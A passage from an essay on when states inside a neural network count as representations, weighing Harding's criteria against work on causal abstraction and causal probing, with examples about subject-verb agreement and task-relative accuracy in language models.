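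The second criterion excludes the "papers" feature in an untrained network. The third helps explain how a state can be wrong, which the probabilities alone don't explain. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person wearing prisms that shift everything to one side. At first, the person reaches to the left for an object on the right. The use of their brain states in reaching can explain why the states are wrong, but the amount of information the states carry about the object's position can't, because it is the same as before.

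*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to a small network that compares two pairs of items. One part tracks whether the items in one pair are the same. If this part is in the "same" state when the items differ, and the network answers wrongly as a result, it is natural to say that the network has misrepresented the pair.

The criteria also make the choice of vehicles less important, because Harding's vehicle can be the pattern across a whole layer, so "starts with S" doesn't need a feature of its own. But the experiments are hard to carry out cleanly. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) explains that an intervention may leave some of the target information behind or damage other properties that are correlated with it. For example, a model might get worse at choosing verbs because the researcher has also removed information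 about which noun is the subject.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts the first criterion almost unchanged, but objects to defining representation relative to a task and drops the third criterion. It argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a test for whether a state represents needn't include the possibility of error. That may be right for deciding whether something is a representation, but Usher and Eliasmith also want to know what it represents. The third criterion gives a reason to say that the pattern represents plural subjects, rather than whichever sentences produce it, because only on the first view is there a mistake to correct.

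Harding's criteria test one property at a time, so they don't replace the comparison between candidates. Whether the subject ends in S, for example, is a good guide to the verb, as is the subject's number. To separate the two, a researcher could use sentences with subjects like "children", which is plural but doesn't end in S, and "physics", which is singular but does. Suppose that shifting the activations to match the subject's number improves the model's verbs, while shifting them to match the spelling makes the verbs worse. Number is then the better candidate, even if both properties are almost equally correlated with the activations in ordinary text.

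The result still depends on the task. If a model has learned from texts that all place the Eiffel Tower in Lyon, the same activations can be accurate when the task is to predict those texts but wrong when the task is to answer a tourist who asks where the tower is.
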